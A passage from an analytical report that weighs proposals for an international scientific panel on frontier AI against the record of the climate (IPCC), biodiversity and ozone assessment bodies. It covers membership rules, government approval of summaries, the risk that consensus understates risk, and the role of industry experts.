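| Oxford design | United Nations | Secretary-General proposes; 40 states approve | The same 40 states | Yearly, with working-group reports every six months |
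| NeurIPS | The conference | The conference, with open participation | Scientists | Yearly session |
| AI for Good Global Commission | ITU | No expert panel | No scientific assessment | Yearly meeting and calls to action |

The outline for the safety panel contains principles but few procedures. The panel would cover only safety and security, have no regulatory powers, and draw its experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society. Suleyman and colleagues wanted it to be free of commercial bias, but they left for further discussion the governance and funding arrangements that would have to prevent such bias. Several of them ran or had run AI companies, so sceptics had reason to ask for the details.

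Companies would also share their data voluntarily. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel to report which models exist, what they can do, who is using them where, and where they might be in three years. They hoped a trusted body would create an expectation that companies share this information, and the panel would protect their intellectual property in return. Where it could not get full access, it would compile what was public. Public information might be enough to list the released models, but it would reveal little about the ones still in development.

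Morse and colleagues would bar from the main committee of 15 to 20 experts anyone who currently works for a government or company or receives substantial consulting pay from one, but former employees could serve. A UN office would screen the applicants, the Secretary-General would propose a slate, and a council of 40 states would approve it. The General Assembly would elect those states for three-year terms, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to all. The leading AI countries would also be expected to have seats, though no rule would require it.

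The employment rule, read literally, might exclude many professors, because staff at public universities are civil servants in some countries. It would certainly exclude the staff of AI institutes, who have tested more frontier models than most academics. Morse and colleagues would include some of this expertise through four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside experts. Up to three members of each group could have ties to industry, and the UK's AI institute would provide the vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks. An industry council would meet the main committee at least three times a year. People with access to company data could therefore contribute, but they would make up at most a fifth of any working group and could not sit on the committee that writes the annual report.

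Bommasani would let in almost everyone. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and others could take part online. This openness makes the process more legitimate among researchers, but it adds less information than 16,000 independent experts would. If the attendees' errors had a correlation of only 0.1, they would be equivalent to about ten independent experts under the formula in the previous section.

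### Who approves the text, and how often

In the Oxford design, the experts' draft would stand unless two-thirds of the council agreed to change it, though a single state could add a footnote of dissent. The council would then approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

With 40 members, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes, so no single government could hold up the report, as it can when a panel works by consensus. But any 14 states could withhold their approval to demand changes, and a coalition of 27 could overrule the experts on a point of fact. Bommasani notes that climate scientists, by contrast, can veto changes to the summary that do not reflect the scientific consensus. Morse and colleagues accept the political influence because they think governments will give more weight to a report they have approved. The working groups would limit the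 damage by publishing preliminary drafts on their own authority, so readers could compare what the specialists wrote with what the council adopted.

The two-thirds rule is also meant to save time. Each working group would report every six months and could issue special reports in between. The annual report would come out in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. To keep to this schedule, the working groups would meet every two weeks and the main committee every month. The members would have other jobs, and Morse and colleagues think some might leave because of the workload, so they want an established organisation to support each group and preserve its experience.

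The UN did not follow the Oxford design closely when it created its panel. The Secretary-General shortlisted the members and member states appointed them. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* questions whether this leaves them independent enough of governments.

Suleyman and Schmidt praised the climate panel as a model for an AI panel run by researchers rather than diplomats or political appointees. But governments approve the climate panel's summaries, so a panel without diplomats would gain independence and lose some government support. They also wanted the panel to avoid primary research, but the longer outline says it would help produce measurements where none exist, which is arguably modest research.

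*Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from CEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects the model and calls even the climate panel's reports "supposedly authoritative". At Bletchley, the UK government commissioned a single report rather than a standing panel, with Bengio as chair and advisers from the countries that attended.

### Could AI researchers agree?

Bommasani separates three activities that the other proposals tend to merge. Evidence generation produces new findings, evidence synthesis gathers and organises them, and consensus formation gets scientists to agree on what they mean. In his view, the *International AI Safety Report*, to which he contributed, does synthesis well and should keep to it. Producing the report already takes more than a hundred people many months. He saw no established process for consensus formation, though he wrote the paper before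 the UN created its panel.

He favours NeurIPS because it can bring researchers together and because its reputation would lend weight to whatever they agreed. He thinks other AI conferences attract a narrower range of researchers. The AI summits attract political leaders, and the tone of the summits changes with governments. In 2023 the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke at the UK summit about the full range of AI risks. In 2025 J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity instead of safety.

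Bommasani proposes three inexpensive pilots:

- A standing working group would discuss disputed questions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- A special track, for one year at first, would accept surveys of scientists' opinions, analyses of conflicting studies and new methods for reaching agreement.
- A debate in the main programme would tackle a question on which researchers disagree, with surveys before and after the conference to measure how much they agree.

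The results would help NeurIPS decide whether to continue. He suggests starting with technical questions that policy already depends on. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of some models to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but researchers have not agreed on which evaluations qualify. They could at least judge which tests measure what they are supposed to measure and how much each costs.

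A commission could also discuss the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. The Biden administration required developers to report safety tests on models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and others would combine it with other measures. Bommasani hopes that discussion would produce better combinations, or at least principles for choosing between a measure that is easy to obtain and one that tracks risk more closely.

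He expects critics to object that AI researchers disagree too much. Some think AI will replace all human labour by 2027, and others think it is an important but normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only after a sustained effort. He adds that people who disagree about the largest questions can still agree on smaller ones, such as the need for better measurement, and on how to reduce an uncertainty. Researchers who disagree about the dangers of openly released models, for instance, broadly accept that they should measure marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists.

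This reply works well for evaluations and thresholds, where researchers can often settle a dispute with a better test. It is less convincing for the probability of a catastrophe. Bommasani acknowledges that the climate panel's search for consensus may have led it to play down extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. If NeurIPS published only what most researchers accepted, governments would hear least about these risks, which are the main concern for some of them. It would help if NeurIPS copied the climate panel's practice of describing minority interpretations.

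He also acknowledges industry's influence on NeurIPS, which depends heavily on AI companies for funding and has people from industry among its leaders. He thinks the conference can manage this influence as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But organizers can usually resolve those conflicts by assigning a different reviewer, and sponsors are harder to replace.

Another objection is that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope. Bommasani answers that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and has widened its scope many times since the 1980s. Getting people to listen is a harder problem. He credits the climate panel's influence partly to government involvement, but his pilots give governments no role.

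### A commission of presidents and executives

The AI for Good Global Commission includes many people whom governments and companies listen to. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists 44 founding members. Of these, 27 are executives of companies or investment funds and three are presidents of countries. Most of the rest are ministers or heads of international organisations, and none is listed with a university affiliation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have members on the commission, but OpenAI was not represented among the founding members.

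The AI for Good Global Commission differs from a scientific assessment body in both its work and its membership. Commissioners meet once a year at an ITU summit and issue "calls to action", which its *About Us* page describes as short statements of shared priorities with concrete initiatives. They focus on public trust in AI, access to it, and its use against global problems. The commission is modelled on a UN broadband commission that has tracked progress and attracted investment for more than 15 years.

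Some of the AI for Good Global Commission's questions would suit a scientific panel. Its *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* mentions the concentration of computing power and the effect of generative AI on young people's judgement. But the commission plans to draw on existing research and complement the UN's scientific panel, and its 44 busy members, who meet once a year, could hardly examine the evidence themselves.

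After the first meeting, on 8 July 2026, ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reported that commissioners had called for urgent action on trust, equitable access and practical uses of AI. People on either side of the disputes about frontier AI could support that without changing their minds. The commission may do more for the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, because executives and ministers can pay for networks and data centres, while a panel of scientists cannot. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) describes connecting them as the goal the commission has the best chance of achieving.

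The membership drew criticism at once. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) reports that more than 45 civil society organisations, academics and experts asked the ITU to give civil society and academia strong representation. ECNL, a European group that works on non-profit law, argues that companies and states should not shape AI governance alone. More commissioners are due to join, so the ITU could still add academics. They would bring knowledge the commission lacks, but to assess evidence they would need staff and time as well as seats at an annual meeting.

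## The climate panel (IPCC)

Most people who have designed a commission on frontier AI either borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or tried to avoid its faults. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the panel in 1988. It does no research itself, and its authors are volunteers. In each cycle, which lasts several years, the panel publishes three main reports, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it, and then a synthesis. The latest completed cycle, the sixth, ran from October 2015 to March 2023.

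### From outline to approved summary

A cycle starts when governments decide to hold one and elect a bureau, the few dozen scientists who manage the work. The bureau invites experts to a scoping meeting, where they draft an outline of each report, with some bullet points under each chapter heading. Governments approve the outline before anyone writes a chapter, so they have a say in which questions the scientists answer.

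Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the bureau members in charge of each report choose among them. For the sixth assessment they chose 743 experts from about 2,827 nominations, according to an IPCC fact sheet on author selection (2024). They look for a mix of regions and disciplines and may pick people who work in industry, subject to a conflict-of-interest policy. The Oxford design for a UN panel on AI is stricter, since it would keep company staff off the main committee. By the IPCC's count, 41% of the experts on the latest physical science report came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63% were new to the process.

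The first draft goes to outside experts, and any expert can register to comment. The second goes to experts and governments, along with a first version of the summary for policymakers. Governments later send written comments on the final version of that summary. According to another IPCC fact sheet (2024), authors must give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, and the panel publishes the drafts, comments and answers alongside the finished report.

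| Report in the sixth cycle | Published | Experts | Papers | Review comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | August 2021 | 234 from 64 countries | 14,000 | 78,007 |
| Impacts and adaptation | February 2022 | 270 from 67 countries | 34,000 | 62,418 |
| Limiting climate change | April 2022 | 278 from 65 countries | 18,000 | 59,212 |

The synthesis report drew another 6,841 comments, for a total of 206,478. Governments contributed less to the review than their formal role suggests. An IPCC infographic shows that 1,891 individual experts reviewed the physical science report, but only 47 governments did, about a quarter of the membership. Ho and colleagues gave 66 countries for that report, but the panel's page gives 64.

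The evidence in a new report is fairly recent, because authors can use papers that journals accept up to one to three months before the final draft. The delay between reports is longer. After the physical science report of September 2013, governments waited almost eight years for the next one, in 2021, though the panel published special reports on single subjects in between.

Few officials will read the full reports. *AR6 Quantification*, a manual count by the German science library TIB, puts the cycle's seven reports at about 10,000 pages. Governments therefore fight over the summaries. In line-by-line approval, delegates go through a summary sentence by sentence with its authors present, and any change has to be consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments only "accept" the chapters, as a block and without discussing the wording, according to a third IPCC fact sheet (2024). In 2021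 the pandemic forced delegates to approve the physical science summary online. The session lasted from 26 July to 6 August, according to the *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service whose reporters attend UN environmental talks.

In a 2016 paper in *Science Advances*, Katharine Mach and colleagues measured how government review and approval change the text of the panel's summaries. Summaries usually grew, by 17 to 53% in the reports they studied, as delegates asked for explanations and additions. Delegates cut text where a subject was politically sensitive and they could not agree. In the best-known case, the 2014 summary on limiting climate change, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared the figures would be used against them in the coming Paris negotiations. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead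 the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject.

The deleted material stayed in the chapters, where anyone could read it. Governments can keep a finding out of the document that ministers read, but they cannot easily add a false one. This safeguard depends on having detailed chapters that the authors control.

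### Confidence and likelihood

Authors attach standard terms with fixed meanings to their main findings, using two scales. *Confidence* has five levels, from very low to very high. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, it reflects the available evidence and the agreement in the scientific literature. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two by judgement. *Likelihood* is a probability, which authors should give only when they have enough evidence to quantify it.

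| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The 2021 report gives 0.8 to 1.3°C as the *likely* range of human-caused warming by the 2010s, which means at least a 66% chance that the true figure lies within it. The same report assigns only *medium confidence* to the conclusion that the Atlantic's main system of currents will not collapse abruptly before 2100. The panel thought a collapse improbable but did not trust the models enough to be sure, so *medium confidence* here does not mean, say, a 50% chance of collapse.

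A single confidence rating can hide whether researchers lack evidence or disagree about it. Medium confidence might mean a few studies that agree or many that conflict. A report can state the evidence and the agreement separately, and a report on frontier AI probably should. A government can fund more studies where evidence is lacking, but settling a disagreement may require a test that both sides accept in advance.

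Readers also misjudge the likelihood terms. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the official definitions, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Readers did better when the sentence gave the numbers next to the words, which any new panel could easily do.

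### What the reports achieved

The panel shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore. Bommasani writes that each of its six assessments has been closely tied to high-level climate policy. Some of the dates fit this claim, since governments adopted the UN climate convention two years after the first assessment, the Kyoto Protocol two years after the second and the Paris Agreement a year after the fifth. But the third and fourth assessments led to no new treaty. In 2009, two years after the fourth, governments met in Copenhagen and failed to agree on a binding successor to Kyoto. Timing is weak evidence in any case, because the panel tries to schedule its reports around negotiations.

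The Paris Agreement is the most cited example of the panel's influence. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), a climate news site's guide to the dispute over the next reports, notes that the fifth assessment has received credit for informing the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C while trying for 1.5°C. The 1.5°C part owes at least as much to small island states, which had campaigned for it since before the assessment appeared. The panel had written little about 1.5°C by then, and governments commissioned a special report on it only when they adopted the target. When that report arrived in 2018, governments could not agree on whether to "welcome" or merely "note" it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

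The strongest evidence of the panel's influence is in how countries count emissions. The Paris Agreement's rules name the panel's documents, requiring countries to calculate their emissions by its 2006 guidelines and convert other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide equivalents with values from its fifth assessment. Without a common method, countries could hardly compare one another's promises. An AI body might achieve something similar if it got governments to count incidents or measure capabilities in the same way.

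Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors took part in workshops for the first "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress, and pushed back when countries made doubtful claims. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate convention, expected timely reports to raise the pressure on governments in the next stocktake but not to change the "fundamental calculations of interest" behind their positions.

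The panel seems to have made agreement easier by taking the basic science out of dispute. The case that it determined how much governments were willing to do is much weaker. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than when the panel published its first assessment.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The panel's most embarrassing mistake was in its 2007 report on impacts. A paragraph in the chapter on Asia said the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, or perhaps sooner, was "very high". It cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article that reported one glaciologist's remarks. None of these sources was a peer-reviewed study. An older paper had suggested that glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink drastically by 2350, and someone may have transposed the digits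 of that date to get 2035.

Review should have caught the error about the glaciers. The IPCC counted more than 40,000 comments on the report, from 1,181 experts and 41 governments. Japan's government asked how certain the claim was, and the authors replied that they had made appropriate revisions, but the sentence stayed in. Line-by-line approval didn't catch the error either, because it covers only the summary and the claim was in a chapter. In January 2010 the panel admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

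The UN Secretary-General and the panel's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the panel worked. A committee under the economist Harold Shapiro reported in August 2010. It judged the process successful overall but found weaknesses that extended well beyond the one bad paragraph. For example, the summary of the 2007 impacts report gave high confidence to some statements with little evidence. The committee wanted review editors, who check how authors handle comments, to use their authority more firmly. It also recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, a way to correct errors quickly, shorter terms for the leadership and an executive committee with some members from outside the panel.

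The panel accepted much of this. It adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors, told all three working groups to use the same confidence scale, and limited its leaders' terms. It had revised its written procedures by the end of a meeting in Kampala in November 2011 (IPCC, 2011). It also set up an executive committee, but without the outsiders.

One of the new rules would cause problems for an AI panel. Authors may still use some reports that have not been peer reviewed, but newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs are not acceptable at all. This rule would have blocked the *New Scientist* article, but it would also exclude the blog posts in which companies and testing organisations often announce their results on frontier models. An AI panel needs some other filter, such as checking whether a post gives enough detail for someone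 else to repeat the test.

### Does consensus lead to understatement?

The glacier paragraph exaggerated a danger, but critics within climate research more often complain of understatement. In a 2013 paper, *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued that climate scientists tend to underestimate change. They attributed this to professional norms, under which scientists admire restraint and scepticism, and a colleague who raises a false alarm loses more standing than one who is too cautious.

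The same four, with three co-authors, developed the argument in a 2019 book, *Discerning Experts*, which studied assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They held that assessors feel pressure to present a single view, and that this moves their conclusions towards what everyone can accept. Suppose five experts think the sea could rise by at most 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres this century. All five accept that a rise of 0.6 metres is possible, but they disagree about anything higher. A report that included only what they all accept would give 0.6 metres as the maximum, even though the middle estimate is 1 metre and none of them has changed their mind.

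The panel's 2001 assessment projected that the sea would rise by between 9 and 88 centimetres by 2100. The 2007 assessment gave 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but that range left out any future acceleration of glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica. Satellites had recently shown glaciers there speeding up in ways that existing models could not reproduce, and the authors could not agree on how to estimate the effect. They said in the text that they had left it out, but a hurried reader could easily have thought that the outlook had improved. The sea was already rising faster than the panel had projected. Brysse and colleagues cite a comparison in which it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, against a central projection of less than 2.

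A survey tests this more directly, because it shows what experts think when they don't have to agree. Benjamin Horton and colleagues questioned 90 sea-level specialists shortly after the 2013 assessment. For a future with high emissions, the panel's likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 52 to 98 centimetres, while the specialists' typical range was 70 to 120. People who answer surveys may be more worried than those who ignore them, but the difference is in the direction that *Discerning Experts* predicts.

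In the panel's defence, the 2007 report stated what it had left out, and a number that nobody could defend might have been worse than none. The panel's projections of total sea-level rise were also better than its record on ice sheets suggests. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that its mid-1990s projections put the rise over the next three decades at about 8 centimetres, when the actual figure was about 9. The panel had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres, so errors elsewhere must have made up some of the difference.

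Temperature does not fit the pattern either. The panel's first assessment projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, and the world has warmed more slowly. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 past model projections, including several from IPCC reports, with later temperatures. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, and 14 were after the researchers accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

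The two main works on understatement also share their leading authors and the case of the ice sheets, so their findings are not fully independent. I think most readers would grant that they show consensus tends to leave out extreme outcomes that experts cannot yet quantify, which is a narrower claim than the general charge of understatement. Many of the disputed risks of frontier AI are also extreme outcomes that experts cannot yet quantify.

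The narrow range in 2007 was mainly the authors' choice rather than the governments', so an AI panel that excluded diplomats could make the same mistake. A way to report an extreme outcome without endorsing it seems to help. In 2021 the panel gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 for very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, and every government in the room approved that sentence.

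### The biodiversity panel

Governments set up a similar body for nature in 2012, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). It also approves its summaries line by line, and in 2019 it reported that about a million species faced extinction. Its mandate is wider than the IPCC's, covering training and the development of policy tools as well as the assessment of research, and its authors draw on the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities alongside scientific papers. It also publishes more of its work as separate assessments of single subjects, beginning with pollinators in 2016, rather than in one large cycle. Its four confidence terms distinguish the amount of evidence from the level of agreement. A finding is "well established", "established but incomplete", "unresolved" (much evidence, little agreement) or "inconclusive" (little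 of either). These terms may be a better model for AI reports than the IPCC's, because readers need to know whether a question is open for lack of evidence or because of disagreement.

### The standoff over the seventh assessment

The IPCC's seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments still have not decided when its three main reports should appear. In earlier cycles they settled the timetable within two years. IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan* calls the debate unprecedented in the panel's history and reports delegates' concern that governments are micromanaging the bureau.

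The dispute is over whether all three reports should be finished before the second global stocktake ends in November 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want them by then, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). The objectors say that a tight schedule leaves poorer countries too little time to publish research and review drafts. Their complaint has some basis, since only 47 governments reviewed the last physical science report. Kari De Pryck, who studies the panel at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, because some countries would benefit from late reports, but that there were also legitimate points about inclusion.

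By October 2026 the choice had narrowed to four timetables, listed in Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026). Two would finish in September or October 2028 and the others in February or July 2029, so the fastest and slowest are only ten months apart. Governments still failed, for the sixth meeting in a row, to choose one. The session in Addis Ababa also broke up without a budget, leaving what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting describes as a serious funding crisis.

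They resumed online in December and agreed on a budget for 2027 early on the 4th. They put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The panel announced that all its planned work could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. Jim Skea, the panel's chair, had said in April that publishing everything in time for the stocktake would require a decision by the end of 2026, so the delay may mean that some reports miss it.

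The United States is also leaving. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump directed all federal departments and agencies to withdraw from 66 organisations "as soon as possible". The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), names the IPCC, IPBES and the UN climate convention. For UN entities, withdrawal means ending participation or funding to the extent the law permits. The memorandum lists the IPCC as a non-UN organisation, although two UN bodies founded it, but it rules out membership, participation and support for every organisation on the list. The orders apply to government agencies, and observer organisations as well as governments can nominate IPCC authors, so American academics can presumably still serve. US funding is harder to replace, and Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026)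 reported in March that the withdrawal had put the budget under significant pressure.

These troubles show that a few governments can block a consensus body's schedule without disputing any of its findings, a weakness that the arguments over summaries tend to obscure. The panel's long record of careful work also did not stop a major member from leaving.

### Copying the panel for AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Participants particularly liked that the IPCC compares the results of climate models built by many independent groups and presents an overall view. An AI body could do the same with models of how, for example, a new system might change the number of successful cyberattacks. Governments could trust the results more if models with different assumptions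 gave similar answers, and where they disagreed, the differences would show which assumptions mattered.

The participants also thought that working by consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that its reports had historically understated the pace of climate change. The sea level record supports the second criticism better than the temperature record does. An AI panel would face similar pressure from companies and from states competing for the lead. Jackson and colleagues think that shielding the panel from this pressure while keeping the legitimacy that comes from broad participation is at least as much a political problem as a technical one.

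The comparison with climate models is also limited because no AI catastrophe has happened against which to check a model. Climate scientists can run a model over the twentieth century and compare the result with thermometer readings. For AI catastrophe, the workshop suggested testing parts of a model instead, for instance by measuring in a controlled trial how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's assumption.

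Participants could not agree on how often to update such models, but they generally thought that updates should follow new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable system, and not only a fixed schedule. An IPCC-style body could do this only if governments let its scientists decide when to publish.

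## Ozone and agriculture: two assessments with companies at the table

The climate panel's record offers little guidance on assessments that need knowledge held by companies. Two other assessments included industry experts alongside academics and officials. Engineers on the ozone assessment helped governments phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, while biotechnology companies withdrew from an assessment of the future of farming before it was finished. Leadership explains little of the difference, because the British chemist Robert Watson organised the first joint ozone assessment and also directed the agricultural one.

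### National reports that disagreed

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They argued that these gases drift to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because it emerges from the reactions unchanged. Ozone shields life from ultraviolet light, so losing it would mean more skin cancer. But nobody had yet measured any loss, and the argument depended on computer models.

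Governments turned to their own scientists. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions continued at roughly their current rate. Its estimate rose from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984, largely because chemists kept remeasuring the speeds of key reactions. British government scientists worked from much the same research but stressed the uncertainties and favoured waiting. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while the European Community, home to several large producers, capped production capacity and asked for a 30% cut in aerosol use. Each side could cite its own experts in negotiations, so the reports did little to bring the two sides together.

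NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and four other agencies, then organised a single assessment involving about 150 scientists from 11 countries. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, published in three volumes in January 1986, found that the amount of the two main CFCs in the atmosphere had nearly doubled in a decade. It projected that if emissions stayed at their 1980 rate, the world would lose about 9% of its ozone by the second half of the 21st century. American and European negotiators were now arguing from the same document, although its projection was not much more certain than the national ones.

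In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of CFCs from mid-1998. The joint assessment was only one of the causes. In May 1985 British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, although negotiators mostly set it aside because nobody could yet explain it. American producers, who expected new rules at home, had also come to prefer limits that would bind their foreign competitors.

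### Engineers on the technology panel

The treaty requires governments to review its limits at least every four years using expert assessments. According to *Assessment Panels*, an archived web page on the treaty, UNEP started the process in 1988 and governments approved four panels the following year. Two of them soon merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Atmospheric scientists on another panel judge whether the ozone layer is recovering, and the third remaining panel assesses the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. Company staff serve mostly on the technology panel, where engineers judge whether a factory can do without a particular chemical.

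The technology panel works through committees, each responsible for a group of uses such as refrigeration, foams or fire protection. Many members have come from companies that used the chemicals rather than made them. Few academics knew how an electronics factory cleaned flux off its circuit boards or whether the boards would survive a different solvent, but the factory's engineers knew, and some had already tried other solvents. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent derived from citrus peel could replace CFCs in much of this cleaning.

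Halons, which firefighters used around aircraft and computers, looked even harder to replace. But fire-protection specialists knew that only a small share of halon was used on fires and that most escaped in tests, training and leaks. Users could stop most of those releases and recycle the halon already in cylinders. Rich countries were able to end halon production in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production.

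The limits on CFCs followed the technology panel's findings closely:

| Experts' finding | Governments' decision for rich countries |
|---|---|
| 1989: users could cut CFCs by over 95% by 2000 | 1990, London: end CFCs by 2000 |
| 1991: users could eliminate virtually all of them by 1995–97 | 1992, Copenhagen: end CFCs by 1996 |

Atmospheric scientists also influenced these dates by giving governments a reason to move faster. In March 1988 more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had thinned over the populated northern latitudes as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it would stop producing them. The engineers on the technology panel told governments how fast they could move without shutting down hospitals or cold stores.

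Edward Parson's history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives the technology panel much of the credit for the tighter limits. It explains that companies were so helpful because their engineers took home solutions to problems the companies had to solve anyway. Exaggerating was also harder with competitors present, since an engineer who called a change impossible might be sitting next to someone whose company had already made it.

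This depended on the treaty. DuPont had largely stopped looking for CFC substitutes around 1980, when it saw no market for them. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. The chemistry had changed little in between. Companies sent engineers to the panel after governments had agreed to limit CFCs, so the useful question was how to comply, and a company that found a substitute could sell it.

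### Where industry expertise misled or stalled the panel

Industry experts knew most about the substitutes their own industry planned to sell. Chemical companies promoted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which Cihon and colleagues describe as ozone-safe but potent greenhouse gases. One of the main alternatives for household refrigerators came from outside the big chemical companies. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and an East German manufacturer showed that refrigerators could run on ordinary hydrocarbons such as butane. Governments did not agree to reduce HFCs until 2016, in the Kigali Amendment. The treaty's scientists estimated in 2022 that the reduction would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

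The panel had more trouble with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Whether an alternative works depends on the crop, the soil and the climate, and growers who would lose money by switching had an incentive to report that it didn't. Members of the methyl bromide committee disagreed for years. Rich countries were supposed to end most uses by 2005, but governments granted exemptions for "critical" ones, and that year's exemption for the United States was more than a third of what it had used in 1991. Engineers from industry were most useful where a substitute could be tested in a factory and where their employers gained by adopting it.

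### Disclosure and a narrow remit

The technology panel manages conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure and does not bar company employees. Members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their employers, and sign a declaration of interests every year. UNEP's *teap members* publishes the declarations, which show that one co-chair is a consultant who has worked with users of methyl bromide. Another co-chair's declaration describes a business that advises governments, companies and other organisations. People with no such ties would probably know much less about the alternatives.

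Governments adopted the technology panel's first terms of reference in 1989, but didn't adopt detailed rules until the panel had been advising them for more than two decades. The current terms, which include a code of conduct and guidelines on conflicts of interest, date from 2012, according to UNEP. In adopting them, governments noted that the climate panel had set up a conflict-of-interest committee, according to the text of the decision from UNEP. The guidelines allow a member with a conflict to sit out part of the work without leaving the panel. The panel also has to report minority views when it can't reach consensus.

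UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* bars the panel from evaluating policy issues, recommending policy or judging the merit of national plans, which gives its members less to fight over. It can tell governments, for example, that hospitals could replace an inhaler's propellant within three years, but governments decide whether that is soon enough. The line between technical advice and policy is not always sharp. The panel also studies how much money rich countries should pay into the fund that helps poorer ones comply, as it did before the 2024–2026 round of payments (IISD), and negotiators use its estimates as a starting point.

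Governments also hear from the panel often. In UNEP's *Annex V*, an earlier version of the rules, they asked for yearly updates on what was technically feasible and how the phase-out was progressing. All the panels produce a full assessment every four years. According to the timetable from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, authors could cite papers in the 2026 science assessment if journals had accepted them by 1 June, and the experts met in late July to review the executive summary. Governments do not approve that summary line by line.

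### What has happened to the ozone layer

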